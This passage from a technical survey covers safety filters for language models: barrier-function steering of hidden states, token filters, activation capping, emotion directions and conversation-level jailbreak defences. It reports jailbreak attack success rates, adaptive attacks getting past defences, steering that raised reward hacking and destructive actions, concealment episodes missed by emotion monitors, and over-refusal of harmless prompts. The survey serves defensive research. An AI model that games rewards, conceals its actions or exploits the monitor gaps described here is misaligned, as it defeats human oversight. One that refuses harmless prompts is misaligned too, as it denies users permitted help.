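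For the robot with a fixed obstacle, K can contain all pairs in which s is at most 1 and at most d. Driving for one second reduces the clearance by s metres, and the controller then chooses a new command no larger than the remaining clearance. If the obstacle is instead a person who may walk half a metre towards the robot each second, the clearance can shrink to zero even at s = 0. No such set then exists unless the robot can back away at least as fast as the person approaches and has unlimited room to do so.

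## What has been proved for language models

A language model writes text in two nested loops. The outer loop adds one token at a time, and the inner loop runs through the layers of the network to choose that token. The steps of either loop can serve as the time steps in a barrier proof.

In the outer loop, the state is the text x, and each step joins a token t to the end of it:

x(k + 1) = x(k) ⊕ t(k)

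*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) treats prompting as control of a system whose state is the text so far. Unlike the state of a classical machine, this state is discrete and grows with every step. *Taming AI Bots* keeps the state's size fixed by counting only the latest tokens. The user and the bot take turns, and the user's tokens are the control input. The system can reach only finitely many texts in a given number of steps. *GenCtrl* (2026) proves that if the model picks tokens without randomness, a controller can steer it to at most Nᵗ different outputs after t tokens, where N is the vocabulary size.

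In the inner loop, each layer adds an update to every token's vector, much as a numerical method solves a differential equation in small steps. *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) replaces the layer number with continuous time. Normalisation, which rescales the vectors, keeps each token on a sphere. The tokens move over the sphere like particles that interact through *attention*, in which each token takes in a weighted average of the others. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) uses the same continuous-time limit.

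The inner loop has smooth equations, which suit barrier functions, but each run chooses only one token. The outer loop covers the whole text but has no gradients.

### Steering the first token

Silvestre and colleagues work in the inner loop. Their model has k tokens with vectors y₁ to y_k on an ellipsoid. A controller moves the first token, and the network moves the others:

dy₁/dt = u

dyᵢ/dt = attention(all tokens) + feedforward(yᵢ), for i = 2, …, k

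The feedforward part is a small network that acts on each token separately. The first token works like a prefix a developer puts before a prompt to discourage toxic replies, except that the controller changes the token's vector from layer to layer.

The network chooses the next token from the last vector, y_k. The toxicity score h₀(y_k) therefore rates the sentence that would result if the network chose from the current y_k. With a toxicity threshold γ, the barrier function is

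h = γ − h₀(y_k)

The control input u moves y₁, but h depends only on y_k, so u does not appear in dh/dt. It first appears in the second derivative of h, because attention makes the velocity of y_k depend on y₁. The relative degree is therefore two.

A version with single numbers shows what this requires. Let x be the toxicity, v its rate of change, and w the strength of the first token's influence:

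dx/dt = v and dv/dt = wu

For the limit x ≤ 10, the filter from the earlier acceleration example now requires wu ≤ 10 − x − 2v. At x = 8 and v = 2, the controller must apply u ≤ −2 if w = 1, and u ≤ −200 if w = 0.01. If w = 0, no input satisfies the condition.

In the theorem, h is a second-order control barrier function if the following conditions hold:

1. The score h₀ is twice continuously differentiable.
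2. The gradient of h₀ at the last token is nonzero everywhere outside the interior of the safe set.
3. At every depth and every state in an open region around the safe set, small movements of the first token can change the last token's velocity in every direction along the ellipsoid.

The safe set contains the states where both h and dh/dt + α(h) are non-negative. If a pass starts there and the controller applies permitted inputs as large as needed, the score should stay at or below γ. Silvestre and colleagues also conclude that condition 3 holds for almost every choice of attention matrices (the exceptions have zero volume). They do not design a controller or report any experiments.

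### Where the first token loses its influence

Condition 3 cannot hold throughout a useful safe set. If the other tokens stay fixed while the first token moves over the whole ellipsoid, some position of the first token slows the last token's approach to toxicity the most. A small movement from that position has no first-order effect on the approach, so the filter has no control there.

The proof does not account for this because it considers one state at a time. Almost every choice of matrices works for a given state, but the exceptions differ between states, so any choice can be an exception for some state. Singh and colleagues point out this limitation.

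The general conclusion also fails. Take two tokens on a circle, at angles θ₁ and θ₂, with attention and feedforward weights that give

dθ₂/dt = 2 + sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

The 2 comes from the feedforward part and the sine from the first token. Suppose the text is safe while θ₂ is within 60 degrees of zero. The sine never falls below −1, so θ₂ grows by at least 1 radian per unit of depth. Starting from zero, θ₂ leaves the safe region within about 1.05 units, whatever the controller does. Slightly different attention matrices give the same outcome, so the set of exceptions has positive volume.

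This is the earlier problem, in which the drift is 2 and inputs are limited to 1. The controller can turn the first token's vector at any speed, but the vector's length is fixed, which limits its pull.

### Keeping a distance from the threshold

In October 2026, Singh and colleagues used the same model but required their condition 3 only in a region where somebody has verified it. Their theorem holds for as long as the state stays in that region.

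They also strengthened the guarantee. An ordinary barrier allows the state to creep arbitrarily close to the edge. With a toxicity threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.499 counts as safe, although a classifier error of 0.002 could hide a violation. Singh and colleagues therefore choose a minimum clearance ε and a higher target clearance h_c, and use a *barrier Lyapunov function* such as

V(h) = ln(h/(h − ε))

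which becomes infinite as h falls to ε. The filter requires

dV/dt ≤ −β(V(h) − V(h_c))

where β sets the speed of recovery. Below the target, this forces the clearance to grow. With their settings of ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and β = 2, the condition works out as follows:

| Clearance h | Lowest permitted dh/dt, ordinary barrier with α(h) = h | Lowest permitted dh/dt, new filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
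| 0.2 | −0.20 | +0.12 |
| 0.3 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.40 | −0.28 |

The result is a *clearance floor*:

h(t) ≥ min(h(0), h_c)

A pass that starts with a clearance of 0.2 never falls below 0.2, and one that starts at 0.45 never falls below 0.3. The pass that starts at 0.2 must already be gaining clearance at a rate of 0.12, because the controller cannot change dh/dt instantly. The guarantee does not cover prompts that fail this test.

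A designer could get the same floor from an ordinary barrier by lowering the toxicity threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. With α(h) = h, that barrier would require a growth rate of 0.10 at a clearance of 0.2, and it would also prevent a pass that starts with a clearance above 0.3 from falling below 0.3.

The theorem also gives a *disturbance budget*, the input error within which the floor stays above ε even if the filter isn't adjusted. Suppose the applied input is off by up to δ, and L is the largest factor by which the input affects the rate of change of dh/dt + α(h). Adding Lδ to the filter's condition preserves the original floor. For the settings above and the simplest choice of the filter's remaining function, the budget is about 0.117/L. Without the adjustment, an error with Lδ = 0.05 lowers the floor from 0.3 to about 0.27, and Lδ = 0.1 lowers it to about 0.23.

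The budget covers only errors in the input. An error in the model of attention or the feedforward part directly changes dh/dt, which the input does not immediately affect. Singh and colleagues sketch how to treat such errors but do not claim a theorem for them.

### A transformer with two tokens

The simulation used two tokens on a circle, one attention head, and a score that rises as the last token turns away from a fixed safe direction. It included 150 trials without disturbances and 40 at each level of disturbance.

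| | Ordinary barrier | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the threshold | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Mean closest approach | 0.138 | 0.298 |
| Typical size of the input (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |
| Crossed the threshold, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
| Crossed the threshold, δ = 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
| Crossed the threshold, δ = 0.2 | 78% | 65% |

The new filter kept a larger distance but used inputs 56 times as large. The comparison does not include an ordinary barrier with a stricter threshold, so it does not show whether the new function is better than moving the limit.

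In 1.3 percent of the undisturbed trials, the clearance fell below 0.1, which the theorem rules out. The theorem assumes that the controller updates its input continuously, but the simulation updated it in steps. Singh and colleagues consider this a plausible cause but have not yet tested it with smaller steps.

Loss of control may also have contributed. To verify condition 3, they checked that the determinant of a matrix is nonzero. In the example with dθ₂/dt = 2 + sin(θ₁ − θ₂), that determinant is positive at every state, yet the first token has no influence when the two tokens are at right angles. The matrix describes movements in every direction of the surrounding space, but the first token can move only along the circle. On a circle there are always at least two positions where the first token has no influence, and the required input grows without limit near them.

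### From the equation to a trained model

Singh and colleagues limit their guarantees to the equation and the score. The equation leaves out discrete layers, finite precision, random sampling and causal masking, and it doesn't bound the control input. They leave even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to future work.

Causal masking, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, is probably the least serious omission. The last token can still draw on the first, and Silvestre and colleagues include this case in their analysis. Finite precision adds rounding errors throughout the network, so the disturbance budget does not cover most of them.

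Discrete layers are a larger problem. If layers were small steps along a smooth path, successive updates would point in similar directions. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured these updates in the Pythia language models and found only weak correlations between neighbouring layers. The first and last layers turned the vectors by nearly 90 degrees. Drawing also on smaller trained networks, they conclude that most layers act like an ensemble whose errors average out, rather than like steps along a smooth path.

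A proof for real layers would therefore need a discrete barrier condition and allow for a delay. In the discrete model of Silvestre and colleagues, a correction at one layer moves the first token at the next layer and the last token at the layer after that. A correction at the final layer comes too late to affect the output.

The first token is also unusual in trained models. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied tokens, typically including the first, that acquire extremely large values in a few components of their vectors. Early layers create these values and late layers cancel them. In the layers between, updates to these components are usually 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the values. A correction of ordinary size would therefore barely change the vector's direction, while a large one might disrupt computations that use this nearly constant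 vector much as they use the network's fixed parameters.

The statement about "almost every" choice of matrices gives little reassurance here because it refers to full-size square matrices, whereas Geshkovski and colleagues note that practical attention heads use narrow ones. Multiplying narrow matrices together gives a large matrix of low rank. Such matrices have zero volume among the square ones, so the statement may not hold for any of them. A trained model could still give the first token enough influence, since a particular score needs influence in only one direction, but someone would have to check this at the states the model visits.

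If the network always picks the most probable token, the exact score has no useful gradient. The predicted sentence stays the same while y_k moves within one token's region and changes abruptly at the edge, so the score is flat with jumps. Singh and colleagues allow a smooth substitute if its error is always smaller than the clearance margin. But if the exact score jumps from 0.1 to 0.7, any continuous substitute is wrong by at least 0.3 near the jump, so the margin would have to exceed 0.3.

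With random sampling, one could use the average score over all possible next tokens, which is smooth. A bound of 0.1 on that average still allows a 10 percent chance of a token with a score of 1.

Even if all these conditions held for one pass, neither paper proves that the next pass, which processes a longer text, starts in the safe set. *BarrierSteer*, which follows hidden states from token to token, makes no worst-case claim, partly because finite training data is not enough to certify every possible trajectory.

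### Filtering tokens by a score on the text

A filter in the outer loop avoids most of these problems because it evaluates the text itself. In CBF-LLM, which Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, describe in detail, a classifier gives each text x a score h(x) that is non-negative if the text is desirable. The filter tests each candidate token t against the discrete-time barrier condition

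h(x ⊕ t) ≥ κ h(x)

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the current margin that must remain. It sets the probability of every token that fails to zero and rescales the others. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that, of all distributions that use only permitted tokens, this one is closest to the model's original distribution by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

As with any discrete-time barrier, a score that starts non-negative stays non-negative if the filter finds a permitted token at every step. This holds for a real model with discrete layers, rounding and random sampling, because the filter rejects tokens that aren't permitted, however they were produced.

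The first of two conditions to check is that a permitted token always exists. A text can have a positive score even if every possible next token would violate the filter's condition, just as a state can be admissible but outside the viability kernel. With κ = 1, the filter never allows the score to fall, so it gets stuck if every possible next token would lower it. The published algorithm searches for 30 permitted tokens at each step and has no rule for when fewer exist.

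The other assumption is that the score measures what the designer cares about. Miyaoka and Inoue tested the filter on Llama 3 8B to make it produce positive text. The score was a sentiment classifier's probability of "positive" minus the larger of its probabilities of "negative" and "neutral". They took the first five tokens of 50 Reddit posts, choosing posts whose opening scored as positive but which the unfiltered model continued in a non-positive way. Each run generated at most 30 tokens, and a separate language model judged the results.

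| | Positiveness | Naturalness | Rejected tokens per text | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.114 |
| κ = 0 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 368 | 0.141 |
| κ = 0.4 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 469 | 0.137 |
| κ = 0.8 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 575 | 0.140 |
| κ = 1 | 0.660 | 0.324 | about 10,500 | 0.548 |

The filter made the text more positive and slightly less natural. But the judge's ratings rose only moderately for κ up to 0.8, even though the condition keeps the classifier's score non-negative. At κ = 1, one text ended in a string of cheerful hashtags, some meaningless, which raised the classifier's score but didn't form a sensible sentence. Miyaoka and Inoue also note that the classifier was trained on complete texts and may score fragments incorrectly.

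Checking every token can reject good sentences that begin badly, such as a criticism followed by a compliment. A second version therefore checks blocks of three tokens. When it chose between two candidate blocks, all of its texts were positive, whereas 30 percent were non-positive for a method that simply took the better of two. With five candidates, both methods produced only positive texts. The block version guarantees the score only at the end of each block, so the text may be undesirable in between.

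Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, add a safety budget to the state. Each token may use up some of the budget, and running out carries an infinite penalty. They prove that if an optimal way of choosing tokens has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability 1, because any positive chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected cost infinite. The guarantee depends on the assumption of finite expected cost, so for each prompt someone must check that a reply within the budget exists and that the system will find it.

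The program, InferenceGuard, replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one and searches among a limited number of sampled continuations. Some versions use a trained network to estimate how the continuations will end. InferenceGuard kept 100 percent of replies within the budget for Beaver-7B-v3, a model with prior safety training, and 91.04 percent for Alpaca-7B, which had none. The theorem applies to the optimal choice of tokens, which the search only approximates.

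## What happens to outputs when hidden states are held in range

Several research groups have bounded the hidden vectors of trained language models and then measured the models' outputs. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested BarrierSteer, which uses a learned barrier to correct hidden vectors from token to token. BarrierSteer builds on the linear constraints of SaP ("Safety Polytope") from *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025).

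### From linear constraints to a learned barrier

SaP describes its admissible region by a list of inequalities:

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ

Here f is a list of features that a small network computes from the hidden vector at one layer. SaP learns φₖ and ξₖ from texts labelled "safe" or "unsafe", representing each text by the hidden vector at its last token. While the model writes, SaP checks the vector for each new token. If the vector violates an inequality, a few steps of gradient descent move it towards the nearest vector that satisfies all the inequalities.

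Chen and colleagues measured the success rate of *attacks*, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. On Ministral-8B, SaP cut this rate from 55.8 to 3.3 percent and barely changed the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But under many attacks this model's replies became incoherent. An incoherent reply normally counts as a failed attack, so a low success rate doesn't show that the model refused or gave a sensible answer.

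A more accurate classifier can make a worse controller. On Llama2-7B, an ordinary neural network classified 97 percent of test examples correctly and SaP's polytope only 91 percent, yet the polytope gave the better defence. A controller has to determine which way to move an unsafe vector, and classification accuracy doesn't measure how well it does that.

SaP learns from the last token of each text but corrects vectors at every token. BarrierSteer removes this mismatch by collecting the layer-20 vector at every token of a labelled reply and giving each vector the reply's label. A harmful reply of 200 tokens therefore supplies 200 unsafe examples, including the vectors for its harmless opening words.

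These inherited labels make the barrier partly predictive, because an early vector is labeled "unsafe" if harm came later. They don't describe a viability kernel, though, because each label records how one reply ended, and the model might have been able to end it safely from the same opening.

The barrier consists of one or more neural networks b₁, …, b_K, each of which turns a hidden vector into a number. Training penalises two kinds of error:

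- At a safe vector, any bₖ is below zero.
- At an unsafe vector, the smallest bₖ is above −ε, where ε is a chosen margin.

The admissible region contains the vectors at which every bₖ is non-negative. These penalties don't depend on how vectors change from one token to the next, so the training produces a classifier, which BarrierSteer then uses as a barrier.

To handle all the constraints at once, Tran and colleagues combine them into

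B = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + … + e^(−κb_K))

B never exceeds the smallest bₖ, so all the constraints hold whenever B ≥ 0. A smaller κ makes this test more conservative. For two constraints with values 0.3 and 0.5, B is 0.30 at κ = 100 but −0.30 at κ = 1, where the test would reject a vector that satisfies both.

### One correction per token

Let hₜ be the vector for the current token and hₜ₋₁ the vector for the previous one. BarrierSteer treats the difference between them as the state's velocity and assumes that the controller can replace it with any input u. When B(hₜ) is negative, it chooses the u closest to hₜ − hₜ₋₁ that satisfies the barrier condition

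∇B(hₜ) · u ≥ −αB(hₜ)

and continues from hₜ₋₁ + u instead of hₜ. An explicit formula gives the answer, so each corrected token takes only 2.4 extra milliseconds on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 191 for SaP with 100 steps of gradient descent.

Suppose the state is a single number, the region is h ≤ 10, and B = 10 − h. The state moves from 9 to 12. With α = 0.01, the condition requires u ≤ −0.02, so the corrected state is 8.98. The correction cancels the outward step and adds a small push inward. If the previous state had been 11, the corrected state would be 10.98, which is still outside the region. A larger α makes this push stronger and brings the state back sooner.

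With a curved barrier, a correction can satisfy the condition and still put the state outside the region. If B = 4 − h², the region runs from −2 to 2. Suppose the state jumps from −1.9 to 3, where B is −5 and its slope is −6. With α = 1, the closest permitted input is about −0.83, which moves the state from −1.9 to −2.73, beyond the opposite edge. Tran and colleagues' theorem excludes such cases because it assumes that the vectors move smoothly and predictably over each step, which is a strong assumption for vectors that belong to successive words.

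### Fixed and adapted attacks

Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on 320 harmful behaviours and tested them on 80 others. They used prompts from nine attack methods in both training and testing. A tenth method, used only in testing, adapts its prompts to the defended model. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with α = 0.01.

| Model | Fixed, no defence | Fixed, BarrierSteer | Adapted, no defence | Adapted, SaP | Adapted, BarrierSteer |
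|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0 | 70 | 67.3 | 53 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62 | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74 | 70 | 19.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72 | 76 | 1.6 |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all the fixed attacks. It also stopped nearly all the adapted attacks on Llama2-7B, but more than half of them succeeded on Gemma-2-9B. The Gemma figure varied by ±23 points between runs.

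SaP did much worse in Tran and colleagues' tests than in its own paper. On Llama2-7B, Chen and colleagues reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 12.9 to 0.3 percent, while Tran and colleagues found no reduction for fixed attacks (6.1 percent without SaP and 6.9 with it). Different test data may explain some of the gap. Chen and colleagues tested SaP on a held-out fifth of the prompts from the attack methods they trained on, whereas Tran and colleagues held back entire harmful behaviours.

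The strength α trades safety against usefulness. These are the results for Qwen2-1.5B, in percent:

| α | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adapted attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.9 | 62.0 | 27.6 | 55.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 |

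At α = 0.001, the fixed attacks almost never succeeded, but the adapted attacks worked nearly as well as with no defence. Anyone who ran only the fixed tests would have seen no reason to use a stronger setting. At α = 1, few attacks of either kind succeeded, but the model also refused three quarters of the harmless prompts, so some of its resistance to attacks at high α probably comes from refusing prompts whether or not they are harmful.

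Tran and colleagues say BarrierSteer preserves usefulness, and at α = 0.01 it mostly does. The exception is Qwen2-1.5B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which fell from 24.9 to 13.0 percent. The score fell just as far at α = 0.001 and under three other steering methods, so the strength of the correction is probably not the cause.

Their guarantee covers hidden vectors rather than the worst case for text, and it depends on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property.

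### Activations and the meaning of text

An attack can get past BarrierSteer either because the correction fails to bring the vector back into the region or because the text is harmful even though the vector is inside it. Success rates alone don't show which happened, but other experiments suggest that the second is a real danger.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) tested classifiers that read hidden vectors to detect malicious prompts. Every classifier was more than 98 percent accurate on new examples from the training datasets, but accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. The paper concluded that the classifiers had learned superficial patterns rather than what makes a request harmful. If a barrier had the same fault, a controller could keep every vector inside the region while the model answered harmful requests in an unfamiliar style.

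Tran and colleagues found that their barriers generalise better than this, at least between kinds of harm. They trained 14 barriers on Qwen2-1.5B, each on one category of harmful prompt, and tested them on all 14 categories. The original model gave harmful replies to 22.8 percent of the prompts. With a single barrier the rate averaged 4.7 percent, and with all 14 combined it was 0.9 percent. So a barrier trained on one category also responds to others. This is useful in practice, but a designer can't tell from the name of the training category what the barrier measures or where it stops working.

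A model's text can also differ from what one would expect from its controlled hidden state. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from the question they were answering. In 3.8 percent of cases, Llama-3.3-70B broke off, wrote that something was wrong and returned to the question while the steering was still active. The researchers identified 26 internal features that contribute to this recovery, and switching them off reduced the rate of renewed attempts by a quarter. The same mechanism could counteract either a harmful manipulation or a safety correction.

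### The Assistant Axis

Activation capping uses a much simpler region than BarrierSteer. It sets a minimum value along a single direction, the Assistant Axis. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted this direction from Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 characters, such as a reviewer, a bard or a ghost. Each character answered the same 240 questions under five versions of its instructions, which gave 1,200 replies per character. A judge model rated how fully each reply adopted the role, and they averaged the hidden vectors over the replies that adopted it. The axis is the average vector for the model's normal behaviour minus the average for the characters. A high value along it means the model is close to its usual assistant persona.

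Let v be a vector of length 1 along the axis, and let p = h · v be the position of the hidden vector h. Capping replaces h with

h + max(0, τ − p) v

If the limit τ is 5, the formula adds 2 units of v when p is 3 and nothing when p is 7. It is the safety filter for the region p ≥ τ. It needs no model of the dynamics and can make corrections of any size, so apart from rounding, p is at least τ after every correction, whatever the prompt.

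To choose τ, Lu and colleagues recorded p in 912,000 samples of normal and role-playing behaviour. They tested the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as limits across various ranges of layers. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful replies and preserving performance on other tasks. They report that this is also roughly the average for a normal assistant reply. The limit therefore lies in the middle of ordinary behaviour, so capping probably alters many replies that were already fine.

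Capping helped only when applied at several layers at once. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of each network.

With these settings, the rate of harmful replies to 1,100 attacks that rely on assigned roles fell by nearly 60 percent. Total performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. The reduction in harmful replies may be somewhat overstated because Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same attacks.

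Without capping, at least 65 percent of the replies to such attacks were harmful, so more than a quarter were still harmful with capping. In all of those replies, p was inside its region at the capped layers. Capping guarantees this by construction, so a failure of invariance can't explain the remaining harm. The experiment therefore directly measures how often a bounded state still leads to a harmful reply.

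Observations without capping would have suggested a stronger effect. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues let models take on various roles, recorded p, and then asked harmful questions. The models very rarely gave harmful answers when p was high. The two tests used different prompts, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Another likely cause is that capping raises p but leaves the other components of the hidden vector as the attack set them. When p is high without intervention, those components probably resemble normal assistant behaviour too.

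The axis also measures distance from the assistant persona rather than harm. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. Across roles, p correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value).

In longer conversations, the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in p, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how much p changed since the previous reply. Programming and writing tasks kept models close to the assistant persona, while conversations about emotional problems or the model's own consciousness moved them away from it, even without an attack.

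Lu and colleagues replayed a few such conversations with capping. In one, a simulated user in distress withdrew from other people, and the uncapped Qwen model encouraged this. The capped model still offered support but suggested contact with others. The replay reused the user's original messages, so it doesn't show how the conversation would have continued if the user had responded to the new replies. Lu and colleagues do not present the capped replies as the best way to help someone at risk.

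### Emotion directions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used stories about 171 emotion concepts to find a direction for each in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, reviews their results together with those in Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a similar organisation of emotions by valence and arousal in three open-weight models.

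According to Peiris, steering Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperation" increased *reward hacking*, in which a model passes a test by a shortcut that defeats its purpose. The text showed no sign of desperation. Steering away from "calm" also increased reward hacking, but the text was agitated, with words in capitals, and openly stated the intention to cheat. A monitor that judged tone could have noticed the second case but not the first. This matters for designs like Gubernaut, whose tests scored how calm the replies sounded.

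In the Mythos Preview experiments, steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering towards negative ones made the model stop and think more often. This is the opposite of what the desperation result would suggest, so a designer who set a lower limit on valence to prevent desperate shortcuts might increase destructive actions.

Even for one behaviour, the relation between hidden state and output may not be monotonic. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, found effects that rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, as an emotion gets stronger. Testing a model at both ends of an admissible interval therefore doesn't establish that it behaves well in the middle.

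Steering experiments provide evidence that hidden states affect behaviour, because the behaviour changes when the experimenter changes the hidden vector and keeps the prompt the same. The direction's label is still a hypothesis. Peiris proposes that the model represents situations, such as having few options left or being watched, and that the emotion directions pick these up because people describe such situations in emotional language. If so, steering along "desperation" would work as a proxy for the situation.

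Some of the evidence for this is weak. Peiris argues that if desperation caused the cheating, the text should have sounded desperate, but a cause can affect a decision without affecting tone. In another episode, directions for hope and satisfaction became more active as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers this odd for a real emotion, though people are often satisfied with wrong answers. A better argument is that steering towards "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a character trait, had the same effect on destructive actions. This suggests that something they share, such as caution, was responsible.

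A region defined by emotions can leave out directions that matter. In the system card, a feature for unsafe and risky code has a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 to the nearest emotion directions. Moving the hidden vector 10 units along that feature would move it about 1.3 units along one of those emotion directions, so a limit on the emotion would barely restrict the feature.

The system card also describes episodes in which the model concealed what it had done. For these episodes, it reports features for concealment and strategic manipulation but no emotion readings. Peiris suggests measuring both on the same episodes. If the emotion readings did not change while the concealment features were active, an emotion monitor would miss the concealment.

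### A barrier on the state of a conversation

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, put a barrier on an entire conversation instead of on the model's activations. Their method, NBF-LLM, can therefore protect models whose internals are not accessible. A standard embedding model turns each user message into a vector uₖ, and a small network updates the state:

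xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ)

A second network learns to predict the embedding of the model's reply from this state, but the reply is not used to update the state. A model that refused and a model that complied would have the same state after the same messages, so the state describes what the user's messages usually lead to rather than what this particular model has done.

Before the language model receives a message, a safety predictor h(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) estimates how dangerous the resulting reply would be, with negative values meaning "safe". The filter blocks the message if h + η ≥ 0, where η is a chosen margin. Hu and colleagues trained the networks on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo that another model had scored for harm at each turn.

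The theorem gives conditions under which the conversation stays safe whatever the user writes next. Checking these conditions requires finding the worst message among all reasonable continuations, which nobody can list. Training instead uses messages from three known attack methods, on the assumption that they are the worst. The result depends on that assumption and on the learned dynamics.

The filter reduced the success rate of attacks on all the models tested. On GPT-4o, a margin of η = 0.001 cut success from 60 to 3.5 percent for one attack method, from 56.5 to 26 percent for another and from 72.5 to 32.5 percent for the third. The same margin also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because it made the filter block many ordinary questions. Llama-3-8B scored 66.0 percent without the filter, 64.5 percent with η = 0 and 46.7 percent with η = 0.001.

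A margin of 0.001 matters so much because the predictor's values can lie close to zero. In one published conversation, the predictor gave −0.0010 and −0.0011 for two messages that the filter allowed, and +0.0002 for one that it blocked. The replacement message scored −0.0009, so a margin of 0.001 would have blocked it too. The predictor's values do not behave like the distance in the car example, where a larger number reliably means more room.

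*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) later tested the released version of NBF-LLM, with η = 0, on Llama-3.1-8B using 120 harmful behaviours and seven attack methods. NBF-LLM's training had included two of these methods. The last two columns show the percentage of behaviours for which the attack succeeded.

| Attack method | In NBF-LLM's training | No defence | NBF-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | Yes | 45.0 | 7.5 |
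| Crescendo | Yes | 74.2 | 60.0 |
| ICON | No | 86.7 | 7.5 |
| AMA | No | 48.3 | 31.7 |
| FITD | No | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| X-Teaming | No | 90.8 | 85.8 |
| Chain-of-Attacks | No | 98.3 | 87.4 |
| Average | | 74.9 | 50.6 |

Miah and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, because they were comparing NBF-LLM with their own defence, which had an average of 14.5 percent. But their results agree with the original ones from Hu and colleagues where the two overlap. For Llama-3-8B with η = 0, Hu and colleagues also found that the success of Crescendo fell by only about a fifth, and that of ActorAttack by more than 70 percent.

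For the other five methods, whether an attack was in the training data would not have told a designer how well NBF-LLM would stop it. The filter was not trained on ICON but stopped most of its attacks, while it barely affected three other methods. It also reduced the share of harmless but sensitive prompts that the model answered in full, from 93.0 to 87.5 percent.

### Average rates and worst cases

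A low attack success rate applies only to prompts like those tested. If a defence stops all 720 attacks in a random sample, then with 95 percent confidence its failure rate on further attacks from the same source is below about 0.4 percent. This bound does not cover prompts chosen because they get past the defence. On Gemma-2-9B, fixed attacks against the same method succeeded 0 percent of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded 53 percent of the time.

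Attackers also succeed more often when they can make more attempts. When Miah and colleagues tested their defence on Llama-3.1-8B against a different, single-message attack, the attack succeeded for 11.7 percent of behaviours within three attempts and 38.3 percent within ten.

Testing more prompts can reveal failures, but it cannot rule them out for every prompt. Ruling them out would require a proof about the trained network and its barrier that holds for every hidden vector a prompt could produce. In Ministral-8B, each of these vectors has 4,096 components, far more than in the systems that Song and colleagues verified. Even such a proof would establish only that the barrier's value stays non-negative. The link between that value and harmful text would still come from the labelled examples used to train the barrier.

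## Guarantees placed on actions instead

A designer can also leave the hidden vectors alone and check each action before it takes effect. In an AI agent, the language model usually writes a request, such as a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out. Existing methods can verify that software even though they can't verify the model.

### A worked rule for payments

The method needs a *typed action interface*, a fixed list of the kinds of action an agent can request and the form that each request must take. Suppose an agent can request pay(r, n), a payment of n dollars to recipient r, where n is a whole number. Its total payments must never exceed $1,000. The program stores the running total s, which starts at 0, and handles each request by one rule:

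- If r is on an approved list and s + n ≤ 1,000, make the payment and replace s with s + n.
- Otherwise, do nothing.

A short induction proves that s never exceeds 1,000. The bound holds at the start, and each request either leaves s unchanged or changes it to a value the program has just checked. With h = 1,000 − s, this is the discrete-time barrier condition with γ = 1, applied to a record of actions instead of a hidden vector. The proof does not depend on why the agent made the request, so it holds for any model, including one an attacker controls. The designer no longer has to show that an acceptable internal state leads only to acceptable actions.

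The guarantee is of little use if the rule is badly written. Suppose the agent has spent $900 and requests a payment of −$5,000. The request passes the check, and s becomes −4,100. If the payment service ignores negative amounts, the agent can then pay out $5,000, which brings s back to 900. The theorem holds throughout, but the company has paid $5,900. Limiting n to positive numbers prevents this.

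### A verified framework for agents

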